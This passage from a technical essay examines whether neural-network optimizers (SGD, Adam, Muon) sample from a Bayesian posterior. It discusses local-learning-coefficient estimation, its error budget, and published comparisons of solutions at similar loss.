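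Scherlis and Belrose measure the region by picking a random direction in weight space, finding the distance at which the outputs differ too much, and repeating this for many directions. With N weights, a radius r contributes in proportion to r^N, so a few long directions contain almost all the volume. A simple average over random directions misses them and, with high probability, comes out too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They therefore sample flat directions more often, using Adam's running average of squared gradients to find them, and correct for the uneven sampling. They estimate the probability of drawing the language model Pythia 31M from its own initialization distribution at one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

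Local volume is related to the LLC, but it is the size at one tolerance, while the LLC is the rate at which volume shrinks with the tolerance. In Scherlis and Belrose's experiments, volume fell with the tolerance at the rate N/2, as it does for an ordinary bowl, whereas estimates of the LLC in real networks are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the gap may arise because they measured differences in output instead of loss, or because they used a Gaussian prior.

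They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an objective that also rewarded poor performance on a held-out "poison" set. The classifier still fitted its training data but generalized worse, and its local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network. This result matches what the volume hypothesis predicts about the landscape, but it doesn't show how often SGD would reach either network, because they produced one of them by changing the objective.

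Scherlis and Belrose think that SGD probably does not sample exactly from the posterior in real networks. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, noiseless gradient descent narrows the distribution of weights along a direction of curvature h by the factor exp(−ht) after time t. The distribution therefore narrows exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, whereas the posterior's width along each direction is proportional to 1/√h. Isotropic noise would restore that proportion, but SGD's noise need not be isotropic.

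Scherlis and Belrose endorse a weaker version in which volume governs only the choice between basins, so that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior measure of the basin around it. This is almost the reverse of the reachable-regions claim, in which the posterior holds inside each region and the path determines which region is reached. Scherlis and Belrose define a basin as the set of weights that flow towards a low-loss region, so for gradient descent without noise and with very small steps, the chance of reaching a region equals the initial probability of its basin by definition. An optimizer with a different update rule has different basins. The definition leaves open the informative question of whether large basins also contain large low-loss regions. They propose estimating how much of the initialization distribution leads to a given trained behaviour,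 which would address this question, but they have not done so.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

Even if sampled and trained networks had the same average test accuracy, they could compute different functions. For example, on 100 two-class test images, every SGD network might misclassify the same ten, while each sampled network misclassifies a different random ten. Both groups would average 90% accuracy, but two SGD networks would agree on every image and two sampled networks on only about 82. Counting how often pairs of networks agree would reveal this difference, and so would comparing the probabilities of whole functions, as Mingard and colleagues did.

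Networks that give the same answers may also differ internally. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared high-entropy networks with networks trained by AdamW on modular arithmetic. Both kinds generalized, but after each network memorized new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. The weight matrices of the high-entropy networks also had a higher effective rank, meaning that they spread their activity over more directions, both before and after the networks memorized the noisy data. The original test accuracy did not reveal these differences, which count against the claim that AdamW samples by volume, at least in this task. The result concerns only AdamW, and networks trained with other optimizers may differ internally in other ways at similar loss.

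The choice of prior can also decide the outcome, because the volume of a set of functions depends on the coordinates chosen for the weights. A weight w drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 lies within 0.125 of zero one time in eight. If the same weight is written as w = u³ and u is drawn uniformly over the same range, w lies there half the time. The network can compute the same functions in both cases, but Guess and Check will find them with different frequencies. Scherlis and Belrose found that some regions of real networks have infinite volume under a uniform measure because certain weights do not affect the outputs, so they used the Gaussian initialization distribution to obtain finite volumes.

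That distribution is the natural choice for a test of SGD, since SGD starts from it. When Peleg and Hein drew both groups from the same Kaiming distribution, SGD kept its advantage. The choice of distribution can matter more in other kinds of network than in their ReLU classifiers, where the scale of a layer cancels out. Pakman and colleagues cite later work by Mingard and colleagues in which a prior that makes random networks behave chaotically weakens the preference for simple functions and harms generalization. Guess and Check could fail with such a prior on a problem it solves with another, even if the architecture, data and optimizer stay the same.

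## How closely loss and learning coefficient must match

Another way to test the landscape account is to train the same network with two optimizers and compare the solutions. Researchers can do this with networks far too large for random sampling, but a difference between the solutions is hard to interpret. If Adam and SGD reach different solutions, the reason may be that the solutions differ in free energy and each optimizer follows a tempered posterior at its own β. Researchers can rule out that explanation by comparing only solutions with the same loss and LLC.

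### What matching cancels

Let A and B be the regions around two solutions with multiplicity 1. To leading order, the tempered posterior gives them the odds

P(A)/P(B) ≈ (C_A/C_B) · exp(−nβ(L_A − L_B)) · (nβ)^(λ_B − λ_A)

The constants C_A and C_B combine the prior density near each solution with the volume prefactor c from the definition of the LLC. If the losses are equal, the exponential is 1, and if the LLCs are also equal, so is the power of nβ. This leaves only C_A/C_B, the O(1) term of the free-energy formula, which does not depend on n or β.

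So the Bayesian account implies that matched solutions turn up in the ratio C_A/C_B, which need not be 1. If the ratio is 3, about 75% of the runs that end in A or B should end in A, whatever the optimizer and its temperature. If SGD ends in A in 74 of 100 such runs and Adam in 31, Adam is not sampling from any tempered posterior. Even without knowing C_A/C_B, one could conclude from these counts that at least one of the optimizers is not sampling from a tempered posterior.

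### The error budget

MNIST has 60,000 training images, and log 60,000 is 11.0. At β = 1, a loss gap of 0.001 between two solutions changes the free energy by 60 nats, which gives odds of about 10²⁶ to 1 in favor of the solution with lower loss. An LLC gap of 1 changes it by 11 nats, so a loss gap above about 0.0002 outweighs one unit of LLC. To measure the constant term to within one nat, an experimenter needs the losses to agree to 0.00002 and the LLCs to 0.09.

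Matching accuracy is far too coarse, because two networks that classify all 60,000 images correctly could have average losses of 0.01 and 0.001, a total difference of 540 nats. Matching test loss is not enough either. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four small networks on 50,000 MNIST images with SGD and with L-BFGS, a method that uses approximate curvature to choose its steps. The best test losses were comparable, but L-BFGS could reach considerably lower training losses. In three of the four networks, its solutions also had higher loss barriers between them. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 0.01 in average training loss adds up to 500 nats, so the two kinds of solution might have very different posterior probabilities.

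Training loss is easy to match because an experimenter can compute it exactly on the whole training set and stop each optimizer at a chosen value. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) matches loss in a theorem about a classifier with C classes that starts from zero weights. Under idealized versions of gradient descent, Adam and Muon, the loss falls steadily from log C to 0, so each method passes through every value in between exactly once. At equal loss, Muon has a larger margin (the lead of the correct class over the others) than Adam. It also has a larger margin than gradient descent if the chosen loss is above a certain threshold.

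These weights are still moving, but the LLC describes a local minimum, so the free-energy formula does not apply to a network that has not reached one. With cross-entropy, this problem can persist to the end of training, because scaling up the weights can keep lowering the loss, in which case there is no finite minimum. Weight decay creates one, but for a loss that includes the weight penalty, not for the original loss.

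### How researchers estimate the LLC

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises when the weights jitter around the solution:

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w\*)), with β = 1/log n

The average runs over a tempered posterior with an added penalty (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖², which keeps the weights near w\*. If the loss is quadratic in every direction around its minimum, sampling at inverse temperature β raises it by an average of 1/(2nβ) per direction. Multiplying the total over d directions by nβ gives d/2. For a single weight with loss w⁴, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. Both values are the correct learning coefficients.

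In practice the estimate comes from SGLD:

1. Start at the trained weights w\* and record their loss.
2. Take a small step against the gradient of nβL_n, add a pull of strength γ back towards w\*, and add Gaussian noise.
3. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, and discard the early ones, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the starting loss, and multiply by nβ.

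Lau and colleagues find that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain spreads out too slowly and the estimate is too low, and if it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, sometimes to infinity. A large γ overwhelms the effect of the loss's shape, while a small γ can let the chain move to a lower loss, which makes the estimate negative. They recommend keeping the Metropolis acceptance probability, a standard measure of numerical error, between 0.9 and 0.95.

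Other researchers look for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) did this on a few checkpoints, varying both the step size and nβ. It settled on nβ = 30 and eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 steps of each used as burn-in. This departs from β = 1/log n, for which the theory guarantees the right answer in the limit. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers use other temperatures because the sampler behaves better at them.

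The temperature affects how far above the solution's loss the sampler goes. With 60,000 examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 5,450. An estimate of 1,000 then means that the sampled weights had an average loss 0.18 above the solution's, about 900 times the 0.0002 to which the losses have to match. At nβ = 30, even an estimate of 30 would mean an excess loss of 1. The LLC is a limit as the tolerance goes to zero, and the volume need not shrink at the same rate over this whole range.

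### How far off the estimates can be

The best test cases are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinearity between them, because theorists have worked out their exact learning coefficients. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared the estimator with these values in networks of up to 100 million weights and found good agreement. In a small ReLU network, SGLD also gave nearly the same estimates as a slower sampler that uses full gradients and corrects its numerical errors. Furman and Lau note that sampling with small-batch gradients is not formally guaranteed to be unbiased, so this agreement is the main reason to trust the method. However, the reference value for the linear networks was the lowest LLC among the global minima, and the minimum they tested might have had a higher LLC.

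To test estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) against exact values, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, constructed minima whose LLC they could calculate, some more degenerate than others. Each of the five samplers they ran seemed able to reach an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate minima but consistently underestimated the LLC at the more degenerate ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two variants that rescale each weight's step, overestimated it at the less degenerate minima.

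This matters a great deal for comparing optimizers. If Muon, say, finds more degenerate solutions than SGD, the bias will differ between the two groups and won't cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated LLCs for attention heads in a small language model, where no exact value exists. Plain SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but wrong numbers there without warning, whereas RMSPropSGLD failed visibly. Hitchcock and Hoogland know of no proof that any of these samplers converges in such landscapes. The usual proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N.

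Errors in the starting loss, which serves as the baseline, also affect the estimate because the estimator multiplies them by nβ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) demonstrates this on the loss u², where λ = 1/2. Using the lowest noisy loss along the chain as the baseline made the baseline about 0.001 too low. At nβ = 10,000, this added about 10 to the estimate, bringing it to 11.0.

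Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST for 100 epochs. At the last epoch, the estimate averaged 373 with the network's own loss as the baseline and 91 with the lowest loss along the sampled path. The choice of baseline also reversed the trend, since from epoch 40 to epoch 100 the estimate rose when it used the network's own loss and fell when it used the lowest sampled loss. The network's own loss is the better candidate because Lau and colleagues' definition uses it, but it is the right baseline only at a local minimum. Cai also treats all of these numbers as measurements at a finite scale, not as LLCs. After one epoch, far from any minimum, the estimate using the network's own loss was −3,161.

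The baseline drops out if one adds the two leading terms of the free energy back together. With β = 1/log n,

n L_n(w\*) + λ̂ log n = n E[L_n(w)]

so a researcher who wants only the total can compare the average sampled losses directly and need not match loss and LLC separately. Even with a perfect sampler, however, Lau and colleagues' expansion of this quantity contains a random term of order √(λ log n / 2). For λ = 1,000 and n = 60,000 that is about 74 nats, or nearly seven units of LLC. Part of it may cancel between two solutions for the same dataset, but the expansion does not guarantee this.

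These errors are large compared with the 0.09 in the error budget. A 1% error in an LLC of 1,000 is 10 units, or 110 nats. Current methods can probably rank solutions whose LLCs are far apart, but they cannot show that two solutions match.

### Published comparisons

Lau and colleagues made the most direct comparison of LLCs between optimizers. They trained a network with 1.9 million weights on MNIST, 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD. The LLC estimates were around 1,000 for both optimizers and varied little between runs, but were lower for entropy-SGD. They trained long enough for the error rate on the training set to fall below 1 in 10,000, so the optimizers were matched on accuracy, not on loss. Entropy-SGD is designed to minimize a local free energy, so its lower LLC is more a check on the estimator than a test of whether ordinary training follows the posterior.

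In Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower LLCs, but these experiments have similar limits. Each setting had five runs, and the experiments did not require final training losses to be within 0.0002 of one another. Lau and colleagues used the same SGLD settings for a whole group of experiments and removed the few negative or divergent estimates by hand. They note that they could not calibrate the values because nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet, so they rely on relative comparisons in which a single factor changes. The trend is consistent enough to be believable. It is evidence that training settings affect the LLC, but it does not show how often training reaches each of two solutions with matched loss and LLC. No published comparison of SGD with Adam or Muon appears to match both quantities.

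Researchers more often compare sharpness, which is a poor substitute for the LLC. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), networks trained at a fixed learning rate had an adaptive sharpness (sharpness adjusted for the scale of the weights) of 0.82 with Muon, 2.06 with SGD and 1.93 with Adam. With a learning-rate schedule, the order reversed, and the values were 0.71 for Muon, 0.32 for SGD and 0.56 for Adam. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers from matched random seeds. They found that weight decay, data augmentation and an optimizer designed to seek flat minima often led to sharper solutions that still generalized better.

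Curvature affects the free energy only through the volume prefactor, but the effect can be large. An LLC of 1,000 corresponds to 2,000 ordinary bowl-shaped directions. If two solutions have this LLC but one has twice the curvature in every direction, its volume is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 693 nats. Calculating the posterior odds between matched solutions therefore requires estimating the volume itself. Scherlis and Belrose designed their local-volume method to compare networks in unrelated parts of weight space, and it needs far fewer samples than SGLD, but it would have to be accurate to within a few nats to give usable odds.

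### An example with two weights

None of these measurement problems arises in a network small enough to solve by hand. Let

f(x) = u₁² x₁ + u₂² x₂

and let the only training example be the input (2, 1) with target 2. The squared error is zero wherever 2u₁² + u₂² = 2, which is an ellipse in the plane of the two weights. The loss rises quadratically on either side of the curve and is flat along it, so λ = 1/2 at every point. All the solutions match exactly in loss and LLC.

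If both weights start at the same value α and follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, then log u₁ changes twice as fast as log u₂ because the input is twice as large in the first coordinate. So u₁/α = (u₂/α)² throughout, and the point the weights reach on the ellipse depends on α. Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount at every step, so they stay equal whatever α is. Adam does the same when its running averages contain only the latest gradient.

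| Training method | Final (u₁², u₂²) | Prediction for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, α = 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.010 |
| Gradient flow, α = 1 | (0.610, 0.781) | 0.781 |
| Sign descent, either α | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.667 |

The posterior has no such strong preference. Under a standard normal prior and a large β, its density per unit length of the curve is proportional to the prior density divided by the steepness of the output. The unnormalized density is 0.15 at (1, 0), 0.14 at the point with equal weights, and 0.13 at (0, √2). A single prediction of 0.010 is not suspicious, since a posterior sample predicts 0.010 or less with probability 5.7%. But gradient flow from α = 0.01 predicts 0.010 every time, and the probability that ten independent posterior samples would all predict 0.010 or less is below one in a trillion.

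A defender of the Bayesian account could object that a fixed starting point is not a draw from the prior. If the starting weights are also standard normal, gradient flow predicts 0.010 or less in 6.6% of runs and sign descent in 14%, compared with 5.7% for the posterior. On this measure, about a hundred runs would distinguish sign descent from the posterior, but distinguishing gradient flow from the posterior would take several thousand.

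The defender could also treat the small initialization as a prior with a standard deviation of 0.01. The posterior then concentrates near (1, 0) and predicts about 0.0002 on average for the input (0, 1). Gradient flow predicts 0.010, which is fifty times larger but at the same end of the curve. Sign descent still ends near 0.667, where the posterior density is now about 10⁷²⁴ times lower than at (1, 0). Treating the initialization as a prior therefore explains most of gradient flow's behavior here but none of sign descent's.

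The example proves that the choice of optimizer can determine which solution training reaches when the solutions have the same leading terms in the free energy. It is less informative about SGD in real networks because its dataset has only one data point. Every batch is then the whole dataset, so SGD has no noise and cannot drift along the curve after reaching it.

### Where matched solutions can differ

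All the solutions on the ellipse predict 2 for (2, 1), the only input that occurs in training, but they disagree about (0, 1), which never occurs. A problem is realizable if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution of answers exactly. In any such problem, two networks with exactly minimal population loss agree on the data distribution and can differ only outside it. The population loss is the average loss over the data distribution instead of the training set, and it equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the network's predictions. It reaches its minimum only if this divergence is zero, and then the network gives the true probabilities for almost every input that the data distribution can produce.

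The conclusion holds approximately for networks near the minimum. If each network's population loss is within 0.0002 of the lowest possible, then by Pinsker's inequality its predicted probabilities are within 0.01 of the true ones on average, so the two networks' predictions differ by at most 0.02 on average.

The argument can fail without realizability. If the target is always 0 and a network can compute only the constant functions +1 and −1, both functions have the same squared error but disagree on every input. Singular learning theory usually excludes such cases by assuming that all the best weights compute the same function almost everywhere. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

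Equal training loss is a weaker condition than equal population loss, and networks that meet it can still differ in test accuracy. Peleg and Hein's networks fit 16 images perfectly but had very different accuracies on new images of the same kind, because their population losses were not minimal. In a realizable problem, if two optimizers' solutions differ in ordinary test accuracy, at least one has not reached the minimum of the population loss. To find functional differences between solutions that have both reached it, experimenters have to test them on inputs from outside the training distribution.

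## Measured differences between optimizers at similar loss

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu et al., 2022) reports an early experiment close to this design. Liu and colleagues trained language models on simplified datasets and compared those that had reached the lowest possible pre-training loss. Models with that loss make the same predictions on text from the training distribution, but these performed differently on downstream tasks, the tasks to which engineers later adapt a pre-trained model. Liu and colleagues could produce these differences by continuing to train after the loss had converged, enlarging the model, or changing the training algorithm.

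Enlarging the model changes the landscape itself, so that result isn't relevant to the dispute, but the other two are. If a model's downstream performance keeps changing after its loss has converged, training had not yet settled into any long-run distribution, and if the algorithm matters at minimal loss, that counts against the exact-posterior claim. But Liu and colleagues also found that the flatter models did better downstream, and proved that SGD's batch noise favours flatter minima. The posterior also favours flat minima, so without the LLC we can't tell whether the algorithms departed from the posterior's ranking or followed it at different temperatures. The LLC estimator of Lau and colleagues appeared a year later. The studies of SGD, Adam and Muon below could have used it, but none selected networks with equal LLCs.

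### A task with two ways to fit the data

The clearest functional difference at equal training loss comes from a very small network. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) used a network that receives one of four items from one of seven input sources and has to produce that item's vector at one of seven outputs. Each source encodes the four items differently and has its own encoding layer, and each output has its own decoding layer. All of them share a hidden layer of 64 × 64 weights, and the network has no nonlinearities.

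Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations: source 1 with outputs 1 and 2, source 2 with outputs 2 and 3, and so on around the circle. The hidden layer is large enough to memorize these 14 separately, but a network can also fit them by translating every source into one common code, which gets the other 35 right too. Both optimizers reached essentially zero training loss, but only SGD found the common code. Spectral GD, a simplified Muon that computes U Vᵀ exactly and has no momentum, failed on the other 35 combinations. The hidden layer's rank was about 4, the number of items, with SGD and considerably higher with Spectral GD.

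Training loss cannot distinguish the two solutions, but the LLC might. In a linear network, a lower-rank hidden matrix usually leaves at least as many directions in which the weights can move without worsening the fit, so SGD's solution probably has an LLC no higher than Spectral GD's. If SGD's is lower, the posterior favours the common code given enough data, and only Spectral GD has reached a solution the posterior disfavours. If the LLCs are equal, at least one of the two optimizers is not following a tempered posterior. Researchers have tested LLC estimators mostly on linear networks, so measuring the LLCs here would be practical.

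### Volatility forecasts

Networks trained on real data seldom reach zero loss or a known minimum. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) chose a problem so noisy that most models have about the same error. Their networks use the last 100 days of an S&P 500 stock's price fluctuations to predict how much its price will fluctuate the next day. The four architectures were a fully connected network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM) and a transformer. The researchers trained each architecture with SGD, Adam and Muon, using 13 random seeds for each of the 12 combinations, and compared the predictions on 564,795 held-out observations.

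After a correction for multiple testing, only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations had detectably different average test errors. This does not prove that the other pairs had equal errors, especially as some of the SGD runs varied a lot, so Cortesi and colleagues also ran equivalence tests. These confirmed that the normalized errors, all near 0.58, were within 0.01 of each other for 45 of the 66 pairs.

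To compare the functions themselves, they took the root-mean-square difference between two networks' predictions on the same observations. Let W_A be the average distance between two runs of optimizer A, and C_AB the average distance between a run of A and a run of B. Their main statistic is

R = C_AB / ((W_A + W_B)/2)

This is a good test of the landscape account because R is 1 if two optimizers draw from the same distribution of functions, and the converse also holds. For this kind of distance, the expected value of C_AB is never below the average of W_A and W_B, and equals it only when the two distributions of predictions are identical. The table gives the distances for Adam and Muon, in units in which the typical forecast error is about 0.63.

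| Architecture | Adam to Adam | Muon to Muon | Adam to Muon | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 2.08 |
| CNN | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 | 1.38 |
| LSTM | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 | 1.39 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 | 1.13 |

There are twelve comparisons between optimizers, three for each architecture. The 95% interval for R lies above 1 in all of them except Adam against SGD in the LSTM. Cortesi and colleagues also report a stricter ratio, which divides by the larger of W_A and W_B, and only four of its twelve intervals exclude 1. The stricter ratio helps show whether changing the optimizer moves the predictions further than a rerun would. R is the right ratio for the dispute about the landscape, because two optimizers whose runs differ in spread are already sampling differently. In the MLP, for example, two Muon runs differ by 0.0119 on average and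 two SGD runs by 0.0749.

In a second experiment, Cortesi and colleagues trained 36 networks, three for each combination, and gave all three optimizers the same starting weights and data order. The result they stress most is that, in eleven of twelve comparisons, networks with the same starting weights but different optimizers ended 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as networks with the same optimizer but different starting weights. In the twelfth, between Adam and Muon in the transformer, the two distances did not differ.

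These ratios are less informative than R because all the runs also shared their noise. Two Langevin processes in the same bowl-shaped valley, driven by the same noise, converge on each other, although each alone samples the posterior correctly. A third process that samples the same posterior by a different rule would not converge with them, so it would look like an outlier by this measure. Shared noise seems to explain much of the largest ratio, 7.8 for Adam and Muon in the MLP. The distance between the optimizers was nearly the same as in the first experiment (0.0548 against 0.0539), but the larger of the two distances between runs of one optimizer fell from 0.0400 to 0.0070. Different training lengths may account for some of that drop.

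The study has a more serious weakness as a comparison at matched loss, because the optimizers matched only on test error. In the paired MLP runs, the test errors of SGD and Adam differed by 0.00002, but their mean squared errors on the training data were 0.4388 for SGD and 0.4471 for Adam. Over 2.29 million training observations, with a Gaussian likelihood of unit variance, that gap is a log-likelihood difference of about 9,500 nats. Stocks move together, so the observations carry less information than the same number of independent ones would, but the difference would have to shrink several thousandfold before it stopped mattering.

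Cortesi and colleagues also tuned weight decay separately for each optimizer, arriving at 0.91 for Muon, 0.01 for Adam and 0.0018 for SGD on the MLP. These coefficients act differently in each update rule, so they are not directly comparable, but they certainly do not amount to one shared prior. Training length also varied. In the paired experiment, the CNN was trained for 7 passes through the data with SGD and 50 with the other optimizers. When Cortesi and colleagues cut the learning rate of a trained SGD network to a tenth, its loss began to fall again. The network was therefore not at a minimum, so its LLC would have been hard to interpret even if they had measured it.

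The experiments show that SGD, Adam and Muon produce different functions when tuned as they are in practice. They don't settle whether the optimizers would still differ with the same prior and training loss, which they would not if the tempered-posterior claim is true. Repeating the experiments without weight decay and comparing networks saved at equal training loss would remove most of the doubt.

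How can two predictors have the same error and still disagree? For squared error there is an exact answer. If f and g are a distance D apart, the error of their average is

MSE((f + g)/2) = (MSE(f) + MSE(g))/2 − D²/4

The predictions of the MLPs trained with SGD and Adam were 0.0593 apart, so averaging them would lower the mean squared error by 0.0009, from about 0.393. Each network's error was therefore at least 0.0009 above that of the best possible predictor, which fits the earlier argument about population loss. A simple linear model using weekly, monthly and quarterly averages of past volatility had a lower test error than any of the networks.

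Small differences between forecasts can still have practical effects. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to sort stocks into portfolios by expected volatility. The portfolios based on two MLPs had nearly the same return for the risk taken (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411), but one required replacing 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%.

### A constant gap between language models

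Evidence from language models seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million weights on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using six optimizers: Adam, Adam-mini, Lion, Muon, Soap and Scion. With each optimizer, training started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order, without weight decay, so this comparison avoids the difference in priors that complicates the volatility study.

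Zhang and colleagues then measured each model's loss on 20,480 batches of held-out text, each 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A plot of the losses after 10,000 training steps shows Muon's about 0.07 below Adam's on easy and hard batches alike. They call this relative generalization invariance, meaning that the difference in loss between any two tokens is the same in both models. It appeared for all six optimizers after about 2,000 steps, and for Adam and Muon also in models of 0.7 and 4.5 billion weights. The size of the gap, which doesn't affect whether it is constant, is less certain, since a table in the same paper puts the average difference between Muon and Adam after 10,000 steps at 0.040.

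Zhang and colleagues use two statistics in this test to measure how much two models differ. Let V be the variance of a model's loss from batch to batch, which is roughly equal for both models, and let S be the variance of the gap between their losses. The concordance correlation is then 1 − S/(2V), and the normalized discrepancy is S/V. They look for a correlation above 0.95 and a discrepancy below 0.05. Both statistics depend on S/V, so the two criteria measure almost the same thing.

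Suppose that batch losses have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. A discrepancy of 0.05 then allows the gap to vary by 0.067 nats from batch to batch. Averaging over 1,024 independent tokens reduces random variation by a factor of 32, so the gap could vary by about 2.1 nats on single tokens, or a factor of more than eight in probability. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true limit is tighter, but a correlation between batch averages is still an insensitive test for functional differences.

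Zhang and colleagues also checked single tokens, on a sample of 5 million, and report the same pattern. This check is much more sensitive than comparing batch averages, but losses on single tokens also vary far more. If their standard deviation is 3 nats, a discrepancy of 0.05 still allows a typical disagreement of 0.67 nats, or a factor of two in the probability of the token that came next. The loss also does not depend on how a model divides the remaining probability. Two models that each give 50% to the right word have the same loss on it, even if one gives 40% to one wrong word and the other gives 40% to a different one.

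Zhang and colleagues trained a model directly on individual examples, and its loss on them fell to about 0.001, while the ordinary models averaged around 3.5. They conclude that at most about 0.4% of the loss is common to all models. They therefore reject the explanation that any two competent models would show the pattern because some text is hard for every model to predict, such as the first word of a new article, and some is easy, such as the second half of a common name.

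That experiment measures the wrong quantity. A model trained on the single outcome "heads" can predict heads with certainty, but every well-calibrated model still has a loss of log 2 on a fair coin. Good predictors share the uncertainty that remains after they have learned the distribution, and memorizing each example separately removes it. So the constant gap is only weak evidence that the landscape decides what a language model learns. A comparison like the one Cortesi and colleagues made would be more informative. It would test whether the gap varies more between Adam and Muon than between two Adam runs with different seeds.

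When Zhang and colleagues trained the second model on other data, the pattern weakened or disappeared. With C4, another collection of web text, the correlation rose and then fell. With scientific papers or computer code, it never reached 0.95, even when both models used Adam. They take this as a sign that data shape generalization in a way that optimizers do not. The result does not help decide between the landscape and the path, because every account predicts a change when new data alter the loss and therefore the posterior.

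A more informative test kept the training data the same and changed the test text. Models trained on FineWeb agreed closely on C4, less closely on scientific papers and code, and showed no clear agreement on random strings of tokens. In the main version of this experiment, the models also differed in their attention mechanism. But models with 0.7 billion weights that differed only in optimizer, Adam or Muon, also agreed less on papers and code, as one would expect for text that is rare in the training distribution.

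The weights diverged much further than the losses. Zhang and colleagues compared models when each reached the same validation loss, to rule out that the optimizers were following one path at different speeds. All the models started from identical weights, with a cosine similarity of 1. At a loss of 3.588, the similarity to Adam's weights was 0.53 for Adam-mini, 0.47 for Lion, 0.38 for Muon and 0.26 for Soap. Hidden states (the vectors inside the network) also drifted apart when models were compared after the same number of steps.

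The comparison of weights is the study's closest measurement to a matched test, because these models are trained on new text at every step, so their training and validation losses should be nearly equal. However, the models were still in the middle of training and had not reached a minimum. A low cosine similarity also does not necessarily mean that the models learned different algorithms, since renumbering a network's neurons or rotating its hidden vectors can change its weights without changing what it computes.

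Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a two-layer linear model with test inputs of equal length, gradient descent, Adam and Muon can satisfy the invariance exactly while their weights become dissimilar. With each optimizer, the model's output is the true answer multiplied by a single number, so every test input has the same loss, and the loss gap between two optimizers must be constant across inputs. The weights separate because the proof lets Adam and Muon keep moving in directions where the gradient is zero, a case their update rules leave undefined. The theorem shows that the invariance and dissimilar weights can occur together, but it does little to explain why they do in real language models.

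### Simple features first, or all at once

Spectral GD may fail on the unseen combinations because it lacks gradient descent's simplicity bias. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first, with a delay before each proportional to 1/s, where s is the component's strength. It therefore passes through a series of simple solutions and can stop at the first one that fits. Spectral GD strengthens all the components at the same speed, so each takes a time proportional to √s and the weakest is finished first.

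Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same difference in a convolutional network, using ordinary SGD and full Muon. They added one pixel to every MNIST image, at a position that indicated the digit, so the network could use either the handwriting or the pixel to classify it. The network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting for longer during training. When they moved the pixel to indicate a different digit from the handwriting, the final SGD network's predictions mostly matched the handwriting, while the Muon network's mostly matched the pixel. On images without the pixel, SGD's best accuracy was higher than Muon's when the pixel used in training was faint. When that pixel was bright, it became the stronger feature, and Muon's best accuracy was higher.

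This reversal is evidence against any general claim that one optimizer learns better features. The linear theory predicts the reversal, which makes the effect more believable. But the experiment compared each optimizer at its own best point rather than at matched training loss, so some of the difference may reflect how far each network had trained.

The strongest claims in Muon's favour have the same problem. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* reports that image classifiers and language models trained with Muon cope better with corrupted inputs, adapt better to new tasks, and have hidden states with a higher effective rank. The comparison gives every optimizer the same training budget, so their losses may differ. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Muon had a lower loss than Adam after the same number of steps, and a model with a lower loss might well have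 better features whichever optimizer produced it. The paper also proves that Muon gives a higher effective rank than Adam or gradient descent at matched training loss, but only in a one-layer classifier.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to draw pictures, pruned them, and counted how many weights they could disturb without making the picture unrecognizable. Better optimizers gave higher scores. But Muon also reached a lower training loss than Adam, and Do and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the better minima, so their result doesn't separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of lower loss.

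Effective rank is hard to interpret even when the measurements are sound. Dragutinović and colleagues took a high rank in the hidden layer as a sign of memorization, while *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* treats a high rank as a sign of richness. Both could be right, because using more directions should hurt when the tasks share a simple structure and may help when later tasks need features that the first task did not.

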